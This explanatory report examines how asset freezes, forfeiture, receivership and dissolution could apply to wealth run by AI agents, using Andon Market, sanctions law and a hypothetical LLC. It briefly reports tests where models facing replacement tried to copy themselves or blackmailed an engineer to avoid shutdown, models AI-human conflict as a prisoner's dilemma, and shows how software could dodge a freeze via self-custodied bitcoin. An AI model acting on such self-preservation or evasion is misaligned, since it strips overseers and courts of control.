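# Freezing, forfeiting and dissolving: legal remedies against wealth controlled by AI systems

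## Who owns the money an AI controls, and four ways to take it away

Courts and governments can use four remedies to take wealth, or control of it, away from people and companies. Under an asset freeze, the owner keeps the property but may not move or use it. Under forfeiture, the state takes the property permanently. A court can also put a company into receivership, where an outsider runs it, or dissolve it, which ends its normal business and leads to the sale and distribution of its assets. All four remedies are older than computers, and lawmakers designed them to deal with criminals, insolvent firms, hostile states and quarrelling business partners.

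Since 2025, AI systems have begun to run small businesses with real money. The sums are modest, about $100,000 in the best documented case, but they make a dispute about much larger sums more practical. Some people who doubt that AI systems could gain power by earning money argue that a state can always take lawfully held wealth back. Whether they are right depends on what each remedy does, how quickly it works, and its legal ground, meaning the fact that someone must prove before a court or government may use it. It also depends on whether the remedy still works once the money has been spent on computing capacity, contracts or paid labour. No court or government is known to have used any of the four remedies against a firm run by an AI system, so the evidence has to come from cases involving states under sanctions, ordinary companies and fraudsters.

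### Title and control

Legal title is ownership recognized by law, usually shown by a name on a bank account, share register or deed. Control is the practical power to decide what happens to the asset. In ordinary business, one party often holds title while another has control. A pension fund's manager buys and sells shares that belong to the fund, and a finance director can move millions of dollars that belong to the company. The law therefore places duties on the manager, whom the owner can dismiss or sue.

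An AI system can manage an owner's assets, but the owner cannot sue it. "AI-controlled wealth" here means assets whose use an AI system decides in practice, whoever holds legal title. The system cannot hold title itself because it is not a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A legal person does not need a mind, since companies are legal persons as well as humans. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants to solve practical problems, and cites the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. On this view, a legislature could give software only some of these rights and responsibilities, such as the capacity to make contracts and to suffer penalties, but not the right to vote.

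The AI agents now in use have not been granted legal personhood, and some legislatures have ruled it out by statute. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder leaves market research, product design and the investor pitch to AI agents. The agents may need to buy data or license a patent, and they can act in ways that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did the same. Yet they are not legal persons, and it is hard to hold the founder responsible for what they did on their own. An order to take money away therefore has to name a human, a company or other entity, or in some cases a thing, since it cannot usefully name the AI system.

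### Two shops run by Claude

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, as it describes in *Project Vend*. The model's instructions included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and gave it a starting balance, with bankruptcy if the balance fell below zero. The model chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder, but it legally owned nothing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge for an hourly charge and, without the model's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler. Customers paid through the payment app Venmo, and for a time the model directed them to an account it had made up.

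The model also had less control than the word "owner" suggests. In the follow-up described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff gave the model no payment interface, so that it had to check with a human before buying anything. When it tried to recruit an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

Andon Labs gave an AI agent more freedom in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the goods, negotiated with suppliers and interviewed job applicants. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC News that the agent has "full financial autonomy" below a cap of about $100,000, although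 his team still approves significant purchases. By the definition above, most of that budget counts as AI-controlled wealth. The money in the office shop hardly does, since every purchase went through a human.

The shop's legal relationships are nevertheless with Andon Labs. Its staff opened the bank account, and the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The lease needed a tenant that the law recognises, and Luna could not have been one. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) repeats Petersson's remark to Business Insider that the signing was a bit of help with the initial set-up. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the agent's budget, and the landlord's claim for it is against Andon Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also formally employs both of the people Luna hired, although a post in Luna's name,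 *On Running a Real Business*, says the company gave the agent "a real lease, real employees, real consequences".

One dismissal shows how title and control can be split within a single decision. In August 2026 Luna made news for firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The agent had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. According to HRKatha, Andon Labs prompted Luna to revisit its policies and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended parting ways, and the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna largely made the judgment, but only the employer could end the employment.

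A court could easily reach Andon Market's money. It could address an order to Andon Labs and serve it on the bank, and the card would stop working whatever Luna decided next. The shop is also a controlled experiment, run by people who watch the agent and expect to step in. Money held under other arrangements would be harder for a court to reach.

### Three places where the wealth can sit

Most AI-controlled wealth today sits in firms with human owners, as Andon Market's does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware, the legal home of many American companies, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (humans). A director can still approve whatever the software proposes. The rules for a limited liability company (LLC) are less restrictive, and its owners, called members, can commit in their operating agreement to following a program's output.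 When a firm has human owners, courts still have someone to give orders to. The owners can also switch the system off, though they have little reason to while it makes them money.

The second place is an entity with no human in charge. The example lawyers discuss most is the memberless LLC, a company that has lost its last member and continues under its operating agreement, possibly with software making the decisions. The company is still a legal person, so it can own property and a court can name it in an order. But it has no human who would read the order, fear punishment for ignoring it, or have the authority to settle. In practice, enforcement would depend on the company's custodians, which are the banks, depositories or token issuers that can carry out or refuse a transfer. A bank will normally obey a court even if its customer does not reply.

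A crypto wallet whose keys the software holds has no custodian for a court to act against, an arrangement called self-custody. A private key is a long secret number, and anyone who knows it can sign a transfer of the coins it controls. The network checks that the signature is valid, not who made it. If only the software has the key, it has almost complete control of the coins, but who holds legal title to them is unclear. A court would probably look for the person who set the software up or paid the money in, and might not find one.

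Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then does harm. They draw on the action in rem, a case against a thing rather than a person. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an ownerless agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. The comparison helps with whom to sue but less with enforcement, because a ship has to put into port sooner or later, whereas the key to an agent's cryptocurrency can be copied onto machines in several countries. An investigator who finds one of those machines may be able to copy the key and move the coins.

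Arbel and colleagues propose preventing ownerless wealth by creating a new kind of entity, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. It would hold the money and the compute (processing capacity, whether owned or rented from a cloud provider), and no transaction would have legal effect without the entity's digital certificate. They argue that voluntary adoption would fall short, so the proposal would require legislation. The problem it addresses matters here even if nobody adopts it. One AI system could manage a dozen LLCs with unrelated owners, and registers that record title would not show the connection. An order against one of the companies would leave the other eleven trading.

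### The four remedies compared

The table sets out the usual form of each remedy. Details vary from country to country.

| Remedy | Who orders it | What happens to title | What happens to use | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze (blocking) | A government, often by putting the owner on a sanctions list (designation), or a court | Stays with the owner | Forbidden unless the authority permits it | Yes, when the authority lifts it |
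| Forfeiture | Usually a court; in some systems an agency, if nobody contests it | Passes to the state permanently | The owner loses it | Only by a successful challenge, or if the state chooses to give the asset back |
| Receivership | A court, or a regulator for some kinds of firm, such as banks | Usually stays with the firm | The receiver decides | Yes, though the receiver's sales normally stand |
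| Dissolution | The owners themselves, or a court | Stays with the firm during winding up, then passes to creditors and owners | Limited to winding up | Sometimes, early on; hardly at all after the payout |

Winding up, in the last row, means paying the dissolved firm's debts and distributing what is left.

Only forfeiture transfers the wealth to the state. It requires a link between the asset and an offence, so it needs more proof than a freeze and usually comes later. Prosecutors therefore often ask for a freeze first, to keep the asset in place while the case runs. A freeze leaves the AI system in its position, where it can still use any assets the order does not cover. Receivership transfers control from the software to a human receiver, who then needs the passwords, the keys and some understanding of what the firm was doing.

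Dissolution is a weaker remedy than it sounds. It ends the company but leaves the software untouched, and any money left after the debts are paid goes to the owners. Owners who were satisfied with how the system ran the old company can put that money into a new one and let the same system run it.

### The example firm

To illustrate these differences, suppose an AI system decides how a Delaware LLC spends its $40m in assets. Assume for now that the LLC has one human member, who signed the operating agreement and has taken no part in its decisions since. The table lists what the company has and who could interfere with its use of each item.

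| Asset | Amount | What the firm holds | Who could block its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | $12m | A claim on a bank | The bank |
| Stablecoins (crypto tokens that an issuer undertakes to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar) | $8m | Tokens on a blockchain | The issuer, if it has kept the power to block tokens |
| Bitcoin in self-custody | $4m | A private key | Nobody, without the key |
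| Prepaid cloud credits | $9m | A right to future compute | The cloud provider |
| Servers abroad | $5m | Hardware | Whoever runs the building, and the courts of that country |
| Advances to contractors | $2m | A right to work or repayment | The contractors |

Half of the wealth, $20m, is with a bank or a token issuer, where an order has an obvious recipient. Another $16m has already been spent on compute, machines and promised work. Whether the remaining $4m can be taken depends on who has a key.

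The firm spends $6m a month. If it earned nothing, its deposits would last two months, and its deposits and crypto-assets together would last four. A six-month lawsuit without a freeze would end after the firm had spent all $24m, much of it perhaps on things that are harder to seize than a bank balance. The following sections apply each of the four remedies to this firm, asset by asset where the differences between assets matter.

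## The argument that lawfully held wealth can always be revoked

Half of the example firm's $40m is with a bank or a token issuer, and one court order to each might freeze that half. People who think AI systems cannot gain lasting power by earning money extend this to all wealth, arguing that the state can take back whatever an AI system lawfully earns. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, has come close to saying so in public.

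In the early summer of 2026 Milei proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such an agent would have neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. Milei answered that, if an agent values its survival or its resources, "bankruptcy, confiscation of assets, or forced liquidation could serve as powerful deterrents", as Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026). Milei's reply was about deterrence, and it assumed that a state could carry out the threat.

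Pearson grants that assumption for money an agent keeps in the regular banking system, where the courts have their normal remedies. Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They point out that under present law the owner of an AI system may take everything it earns "without consequence", and that the system's trading partners may refuse to pay it. They think this is dangerous. The power they describe also belongs mainly to the owner. An owner who has kept control of a solvent company can take money out of it without giving a reason, whereas a government needs a legal ground.

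### Six premises

The optimist concludes that a state could remove any power an AI system gains from lawful earnings. This follows only if six things are true. The table lists them, along with the sections that give evidence on each.

| | Premise | Sections with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wealth is a claim that other people honour, so they can stop honouring it | How an asset freeze works |
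| 2 | The state can find the wealth and connect it to the AI system | Companies without members, and who gets their assets; Freezing assets across borders |
| 3 | Some legal ground allows the state to act | How civil and criminal forfeiture work; The missing legal ground for taking lawfully earned wealth; Court-ordered dissolution of a company |
| 4 | The state acts before the firm moves or spends the wealth | How fast money can be frozen after a fraud is detected |
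| 5 | What the wealth has bought is still within reach | Whether a freeze reaches contracts, prepaid compute and hired labour; Putting a running firm under a receiver or trustee |
| 6 | Officials are willing to act | Freezes of state wealth, from Iran in 1979 to Russia since 2022; Owners' rights, due process and pressure from those who depend on the firm |

Lawfully held wealth can always be revoked only if all six premises hold in every case. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold together in only 53% of cases. In practice the premises would not be independent, since a government that finds the money early also has longer to act, so the figure is only a rough guide to how demanding the claim is.

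A weaker version of the argument is that the wealth is revocable in principle. That amounts to little more than premises 1 and 3, that somebody honours the claim and that some law would permit an order. The example firm's bank deposits would last two months if it earned nothing. On any day in those two months, a court with a legal ground could freeze the remaining balance. If no court did, the firm would spend all the money, even though every dollar had been revocable until it was spent. An AI system gains power by spending money, for instance on training a better model or signing up suppliers who come to depend on it. An order that reaches only the remaining balance would not undo those gains.

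The argument that lawfully held wealth can always be revoked is stronger for a firm that needs a constant flow of money. If its servers shut down when it stops paying rent, a late freeze can still halt it, and the money it has already spent matters less. Whether it is enough that wealth can be revoked in principle therefore depends on how much of the firm's position would survive the loss of its income.

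### Companies whose controllers nobody knows

In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor LoPucki (2018) gives reasons to doubt premise 2. Algorithmic entities are companies and other legal entities with no human controllers. They can exist because anyone can put software in charge of an LLC, as another law professor, Shawn Bayern, showed. Such an entity gives the software a name to trade under and conceals that software is behind it. It can own property, and it has other rights that the software can exercise, including the rights to have a lawyer and to be free from unreasonable search and seizure.

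LoPucki traces the problem to how governments register companies. Software may lawfully have sole control of most kinds of entity in most countries. Governments, particularly American states, cannot tell who controls the entities they register, and when he wrote, most of those states sold anonymous ones. Stricter rules in one place would achieve little, because a company can move its registration elsewhere and states compete for the business. He expects software-controlled entities to prosper most in crime, where it helps that the police cannot arrest software.

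His argument is a forecast, and it applies more to identifying the controller than to taking the money. A court can freeze a named LLC's bank account without knowing that software runs the LLC. The controller's identity matters when the state wants to stop every company that one AI system runs, or when the legal ground for acting depends on who controls the company.

How well the authorities trace money also depends on whether its holder resists. Pearson cites a 2011 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which found that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds. Launderers hide their money, while a lawful firm keeps most of its money in accounts under its own name, so the figure would greatly understate how much authorities could seize from the example firm as it stands. It is more relevant to a firm whose AI system expects a seizure.

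### A reason to strike first

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start their argument from the expectation of losing everything. They model two players, humans and AI systems, whose goals conflict. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or bringing them under total control. An attack by AI systems is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side's payoff is the value it ends up with.

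| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the humans because the payoffs are symmetrical. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the numbers matters. That relationship rests on their assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys value, and that it is better to attack than to be attacked.

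In this game, the threat of confiscation or a fine does not deter an AI system that already expects to be shut down, because it has nothing further to lose. A legal ban on deleting AI systems might help, but not reliably. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans still exploit the AI systems but treat them somewhat better, which leaves 1,500 for AI systems that obey and 3,500 for humans. Obeying is then better for the AI systems than attacking, which would bring them 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the ban could not work. AI systems would need more than 1,000 to obey, humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to ignoring them, and 3,999 is too little for both.

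Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Humans and AI systems can trade repeatedly, and each trade creates value. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while an attack ends all further trade. After 1,667 exchanges each side has made 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful one-sided attack. The right to contract would be nearly useless without the right to own property, because a government or a private person could take an AI system's proceeds.

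The figure of 1,667 assumes that the rights last. The article says that discounting, valuing later gains less than present ones, would in general only raise the number of exchanges required, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number is sufficient. Suppose that after each exchange there is a constant chance, *p*, that the state revokes the rights and ends the trade, leaving past earnings alone. The expected total is then 3/*p*, which is more than 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. The payoffs are illustrative, so this threshold is too. But the calculation shows that a government that keeps the power to take everything at will weakens the AI systems' reason to go on trading, even if it seldom uses the power.

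The model applies to a wide range of AI systems between two extremes. A system that humans can reliably control gains nothing by attacking, and Salib and Goldstein put present systems in this class. They also think that no legal right would restrain a system powerful enough to defeat humanity at little cost. Even between these extremes, mutual attack remains possible after the law grants the rights, because each side will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

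The evidence on how current models respond to such threats comes from artificial tests. Pearson cites experiments by the AI testing group Apollo Research in which models facing replacement sometimes tried to copy themselves to other servers or delete their successors. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair instead of accepting shutdown, in a scenario that Anthropic had built to leave it only those two options. None of these experiments tested how a model behaves when it could keep its position by obeying the law.

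### Why the other states do not take Alaska

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, makes a similar proposal without assuming that AI systems will want to buy human labour. He puts the total wealth of Alaska, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a civil war against them. He thinks they do not mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. People who feared they might be next would stop working and investing, and the winners would find little to buy. His historical example is War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' produce and banned private trade. Within a few years, Lenin gave up trying to abolish property.

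Assadi uses the example mainly to explain why AI systems with property of their own would not expropriate humans. It also bears on premise 6, the willingness of officials to act, when a government wants to take AI-controlled wealth. It has less force against an order that targets one firm for its own conduct. Governments regularly take property from convicted criminals without frightening investors, because other owners can see how to avoid the same treatment. The comparison fits better if a government takes wealth simply because an AI system controls it. If the AI-controlled firms have human owners, as most do now, the government would also be expropriating humans.

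When the authorities take wealth from only one group, the harm to trade can still spread. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, whose victims had to surrender all their assets. Foreign merchants who had lent to a Portuguese trader could not recover the money once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with other Portuguese traders.

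A government might try to contain the damage by announcing that only humans have secure property. Assadi thinks this rule would give AI systems a shared grievance to unite around, and compares the result to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate killing. The comparison assumes that AI systems would resent or at least resist their position, and there is little evidence of that in the firms now trading. Assadi also considers the reverse rule, under which only AI systems would have secure property, as one of three ways his argument could fail. The others are a single AI system that overtakes everyone else, and AI systems that coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules among themselves.

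### Property as something to lose

Rights that no court could override would create a different danger, since an AI system could spend its wealth on weapons, political influence or improvements to itself. Salib and Goldstein would instead make an AI system's rights conditional on duties, such as a ban on improving its own capabilities without human oversight. Courts would base the penalty for a breach on how far it had helped the system towards power that nobody could check, so the penalty could be heavy even before any harm had occurred. If the system owned property, courts could take it as a penalty.

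The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AI systems with legal rights would have less reason to deceive people. It claims that at roughly human ability, even a system that wanted only to make paperclips would do better by trading than by stealing, which could get it switched off. A commenter replied that the system would make even more paperclips if it both owned property and broke the law undetected, so changing what the law allows would not end the contest over enforcement. In the commenter's view, property rights can give the state more ways to punish an AI system, but they do not reduce the need to detect violations.

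According to Pearson, assets can deter an agent that nobody can trace to an accountable person or company only if the agent's identity persists between the offence and the penalty, it values money, and courts can find and seize what it has. Most agents are likely to value money because they need to buy compute to run. Even wealth in a hidden currency has to pass through a visible market to buy hardware or electricity. An agent could still pay a human to hold the account, or abandon a company that a court had fined and carry on through another.

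The size of the penalty also matters. Liability deters only up to the value of the assets that a court can seize, a limit the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Pearson gives the example of a child, who may be no more careful when told that a mistake would cost $10 million than when told it would cost $10,000. A penalty that takes all of an agent's money also takes away its compute, which comes close to shutting it down, and an agent facing that has no reason to cooperate. A fine leaves it with a future inside the legal system. Pearson expects fines to restrain agents already inclined to obey, but doubts that they would restrain a malicious one.

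The deterrent that Milei describes therefore works only if the agent can avoid confiscation by behaving lawfully. Lawful behaviour offers no protection against a power to take back lawfully held wealth at any time, so a state that relies on that power gives up much of the deterrent and has to find and take the money before the firm spends it.

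## How an asset freeze works

An asset freeze can stop a firm from spending its money long before a trial could end, because it postpones the question of who should own the property. In the United States, the Treasury can impose one without asking a judge or warning the owner.

### From the emergency to the blocked account

The Treasury's power comes from the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The president must explain the decision to Congress and report again at least every six months, but Congress does not have to approve it first.

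The president then issues an executive order describing the conduct that can lead to a freeze. Order 13818 of December 2017, for example, covers serious human rights abuse and corruption. The detailed rules under that order, set out in eCFR's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), are typical of American blocking rules. Under them, the Treasury secretary designates a foreign person by deciding, after consulting the secretary of state and the attorney general, that the person fits one of the order's descriptions. The Treasury's sanctions agency, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), adds the person to its public list, which banks use to screen customers and payments.

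The freeze covers everything the person owns that is in the United States, or that an American person or company holds anywhere. The bank must refuse withdrawals, hold any money that arrives, and keep the funds in an interest-bearing account. It has 10 business days to report the freeze, according to OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property*. It must then report by 30 September each year what it was still holding on 30 June, according to OFAC's *Reminder to File the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026).

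Banks have good reason to act quickly. A breach of IEEPA can bring a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is larger, and a wilful breach can bring 20 years in prison. A bank that blocks an account in good faith is not liable to its customer for doing so.

The freeze can take effect at once because the owner has no right to a hearing beforehand and does not have to do anything. A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records, and the bank can stop payments from it whether the customer is a person, a company or a piece of software. The prohibition starts when the bank learns of the designation or when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, its official journal, whichever comes first. Any later transfer is legally void. OFAC can also order a bank in writing to block particular property, and the bank then tells the customer promptly.

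### The 50 percent rule

People on the list often hold their wealth through companies that are not on it. Under the 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one blocked person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the company is blocked. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both are blocked, although the person's share of B is only a quarter.

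The rule depends on ownership, not control. Under the Magnitsky rules on eCFR, a company is not blocked solely because a blocked person runs it. OFAC can designate such a company separately, but until it does, banks may keep serving it if they do not deal with the blocked person.

This is a serious gap when AI systems control companies. The rule would not connect companies with unrelated owners just because one AI system ran them all, and an LLC without owners would have no ownership stakes to count.

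OFAC looks beyond formal ownership when it suspects that a blocked person is hiding an interest in property. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) tells banks and investors to consider "underlying practical and economic realities", including who still uses or manages the property. It gives the example of Heritage Trust in Delaware. Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian businessman whom OFAC had designated in 2018, kept an interest in the trust through shell companies and front persons. The trust held more than $1 billion, according to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, but OFAC did not issue its blocking notice until June 2022.

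The investment firm GVA Capital relied on a legal opinion that one of Kerimov's investment vehicles was not blocked, because blocked persons owned less than half of it. OFAC fined the firm $216 million in 2025, on the ground that its managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov still had an interest in the vehicle.

The guidance, which does not have the force of law, would be useful against a designated owner who gave up an LLC on paper but let the same software keep running it for his benefit. One of its examples is a drug-trafficking company that reopened under a new name, with new nominal owners, and carried on its old business. But OFAC is looking for a blocked person with a hidden interest, and if several companies are connected only by the AI system that runs them, there may be no such person.

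### Licences

OFAC can permit payments that the freeze would otherwise forbid. A general licence covers a whole class of transactions, while a specific licence is issued at one applicant's request. Under the Magnitsky rules, a bank may deduct its normal service charges from a blocked account. Lawyers may represent the owner in a challenge to the freeze, but they need separate authority to collect their fees.

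Without a licence, the bank may not pay the owner's debts, even those from before the freeze, and the owner's cards stop working. The owner is responsible for the cost of maintaining blocked property, such as a building or a ship, and may not use blocked money for it.

For a firm run by an AI system, OFAC could use licences to choose which parts of the business survived. For example, it could let the firm pay its human staff but not its cloud bill. That would reduce the harm to employees, which is one reason officials might hesitate to freeze a large firm.

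### Blocking during an investigation

Gathering the evidence for a full designation takes time, and the target may learn of the investigation and move the money. In October 2001 Congress amended IEEPA to let the government block property during an investigation. The owner gets no notice, and the law sets no time limit. Banks treat the property as if the designation were final.

OFAC has seldom used its power to block assets pending investigation. Kendler-Kretsch (2025), in *Targeting Dynamic Illicit Financing Networks with Blocked Pending Investigation (BPI) Listings*, counted 45 such listings since 2001, of which 82% led to a formal designation. Officials need a reasonable basis for a listing, but the evidence can include newspaper articles and hearsay. In June 2024 OFAC listed seven companies in the United Arab Emirates, without a press release, over their possible links to one side in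 Sudan's civil war. It formally designated all seven in January 2025.

Other investigations ended without a designation. OFAC listed four companies in September 2023 over their links to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and removed one of them six months later. Two of the earlier targets spent seven and eight years on the list before OFAC removed them. Kendler-Kretsch wrote the briefing for The Sentry, which favours wider use of the power. The 82% also comes from cases that OFAC itself selected, so it may be a poor guide to how often officials would be right about an unfamiliar kind of firm.

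Since 2023 these investigations have taken six to eight months. By the time OFAC decided, the example firm's suppliers would probably have gone unpaid for months. A provisional freeze could ruin the firm before anyone had shown that it did anything wrong.

### Freezes in Europe and in the courts

In the European Union, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has the power to freeze assets. It adopts a decision and a regulation that set out the grounds for listing, and names people and companies under those grounds. In December 2025, it added a ground for people involved in hostile activities by Belarus, after balloons from Belarus had entered Lithuanian airspace. Mayer Brown's *EU Fast-Tracks New Russia and Belarus Sanctions* (2025) notes that sanctions need the agreement of every member state. The Council must also unanimously renew its measures against Russia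 every six months, so a single government can end them by refusing.

The Council can also list the EU's own citizens. In the same month it froze the assets of 12 people, including French citizens, over Russian propaganda, cyberattacks and similar activities. IEEPA, by contrast, applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, which could make it hard to use against a purely American firm.

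British police and some other agencies can ask a magistrates' court for an account freezing order under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. They need reasonable grounds to suspect that the money comes from unlawful conduct or that someone intends to use it for such conduct, but they do not need a foreign threat. The court can make the order without telling the account holder if a warning would defeat its purpose.

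A claimant in a private lawsuit can ask an English court for a freezing injunction to stop the defendant from getting rid of assets before judgment. American federal courts have a much narrower power to do this. The injunction is addressed to the defendant, whom the court can punish for contempt, and banks that know about it must not help to break it. An AI system has no reason to fear prison, so the injunction's effect on the example firm would depend mainly on the banks. The injunction would also normally let the firm keep paying its ordinary business expenses, which could use up most of the money.

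| | Who decides | What they need | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blocking order | The Treasury, under a president's order | A declared foreign threat and a person who fits the order | All the person's property within US reach | Until the government lifts it |
| EU listing | The Council, unanimously | A person who fits the grounds for listing | All the person's assets within EU reach | Until the Council lifts it or fails to renew it |
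| UK account freezing order | A magistrates' court | Reasonable grounds to suspect a link to unlawful conduct | The money in a particular account | Normally up to two years |
| English freezing injunction | A judge | A good arguable claim and a real risk that the assets will disappear | Usually assets up to the value of the claim | Usually until judgment |

### What the owner keeps

A freeze does not transfer title, so the blocked account stays in the owner's name and earns interest at a commercial rate. OFAC can have blocked property sold, but the proceeds go into another blocked account in the owner's name. Without a licence, a creditor who wins a lawsuit against the owner cannot collect from the account, and the bank cannot use the balance to cover what the owner owes it. If OFAC lifts the freeze, the owner gets the money back with the interest.

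IEEPA allows the president to confiscate property only if the country is fighting an armed conflict or if another state or its citizens have attacked it. The property must also belong to a foreign person, organisation or country that the president determines has planned, authorised, aided or taken part in the hostilities or attack. Outside those conditions, the government can use IEEPA to keep property frozen, as it has for decades with some Iranian assets, but not to take ownership of it.

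### The example firm's money

Suppose OFAC designates the example firm's single member, a foreign national. He owns all of the LLC, so the 50 percent rule blocks it too, although it is a Delaware company and its name is not on the list. The AI system that runs the firm still has whatever passwords and keys it had before the designation.

The $12m in bank deposits is easy to freeze. An American bank must stop payments as soon as it knows of the designation, and the software can then only apply for a licence or have the firm's lawyers challenge the decision.

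The issuers of the main stablecoins can block an address, so they could stop the firm's $8m from moving. Tether (2026), which issues the largest stablecoin, announced in April that it had frozen $344m at two addresses after receiving information from American authorities. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether often acts before formal legal proceedings begin, and that since December 2023 its policy has been to freeze wallets associated with people on OFAC's list.

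The GENIUS Act, a US statute on stablecoins, will require issuers to be able to "block, freeze, and reject" unlawful transactions and to obey lawful orders (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Regulators had issued no final rules by August 2026, so the act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *Stablecoin Compliance Requirements Under the GENIUS Act* (Wüst, 2026).

The issuer also has to know which addresses belong to the firm. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) describes a draft rule under which an issuer must freeze only tokens or wallets that it can identify with "reasonable particularity". If the software had divided the $8m among 80 new addresses, investigators would have to trace all of them. They probably could if the transfers came straight from a known wallet, because the blockchain records transfers publicly, but the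 software could keep moving tokens from any address they had not yet traced.

No one can block the $4m in bitcoin in this way, since bitcoin has no issuer. OFAC can publish the addresses "to alert the public" (OFAC, 2018), but this does not stop the coins from moving. An OFAC listing in July 2026 included assets with and without an issuer. Tether froze its tokens at 131 addresses on the TRON blockchain, according to *Tether freezes 131 TRON wallets after updated U.S. OFAC sanctions*. The same listing named three addresses for Monero, a cryptocurrency that, like bitcoin, has no issuer.

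The listing would still make the bitcoin harder to use. OFAC (2021) guidance would require an American exchange that received the coins to "deny all parties access" to them, and American suppliers could not lawfully accept them as payment. To spend the coins, the software would need a seller or an exchange that was outside American jurisdiction or did not check where the coins came from.

The freeze would therefore block $20m of the $24m that the firm could readily spend. The remaining $4m would cover about 20 days of its usual spending, if it earned nothing and its suppliers took bitcoin. If the software had exchanged the stablecoins for bitcoin a week before the designation and kept the keys itself, it would have had $12m left, enough for two months.

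## Freezes of state wealth, from Iran in 1979 to Russia since 2022

President Jimmy Carter was the first to use IEEPA, against Iran in 1979. Governments have since frozen the reserves of several other countries, in sums far larger than any company's. These cases show how quickly a government can block wealth and what it manages to do with it afterwards.

### Iran, 1979 to 1981

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On 14 November Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. Within hours President Carter signed Executive Order 12170, which blocked all property of the Iranian government and its central bank that was subject to American jurisdiction. The order froze about $12bn, including gold that Iran kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

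More than $5bn of this was in foreign branches of American banks, mostly in London. Iran's central bank sued for it in London and Paris, arguing that local law governed the deposits, so an American president could not forbid a London branch to repay them. The two governments settled before any court decided the point.

An English judge ruled on the same question in 1987, after President Reagan had frozen Libya's assets, and ordered the New York bank Bankers Trust to pay a Libyan state bank about $292m. English law governed the Libyan bank's London account, and Bankers Trust could repay the money in London without breaking American law in New York. An American freeze may therefore fail to hold money that an American bank owes through a foreign branch.

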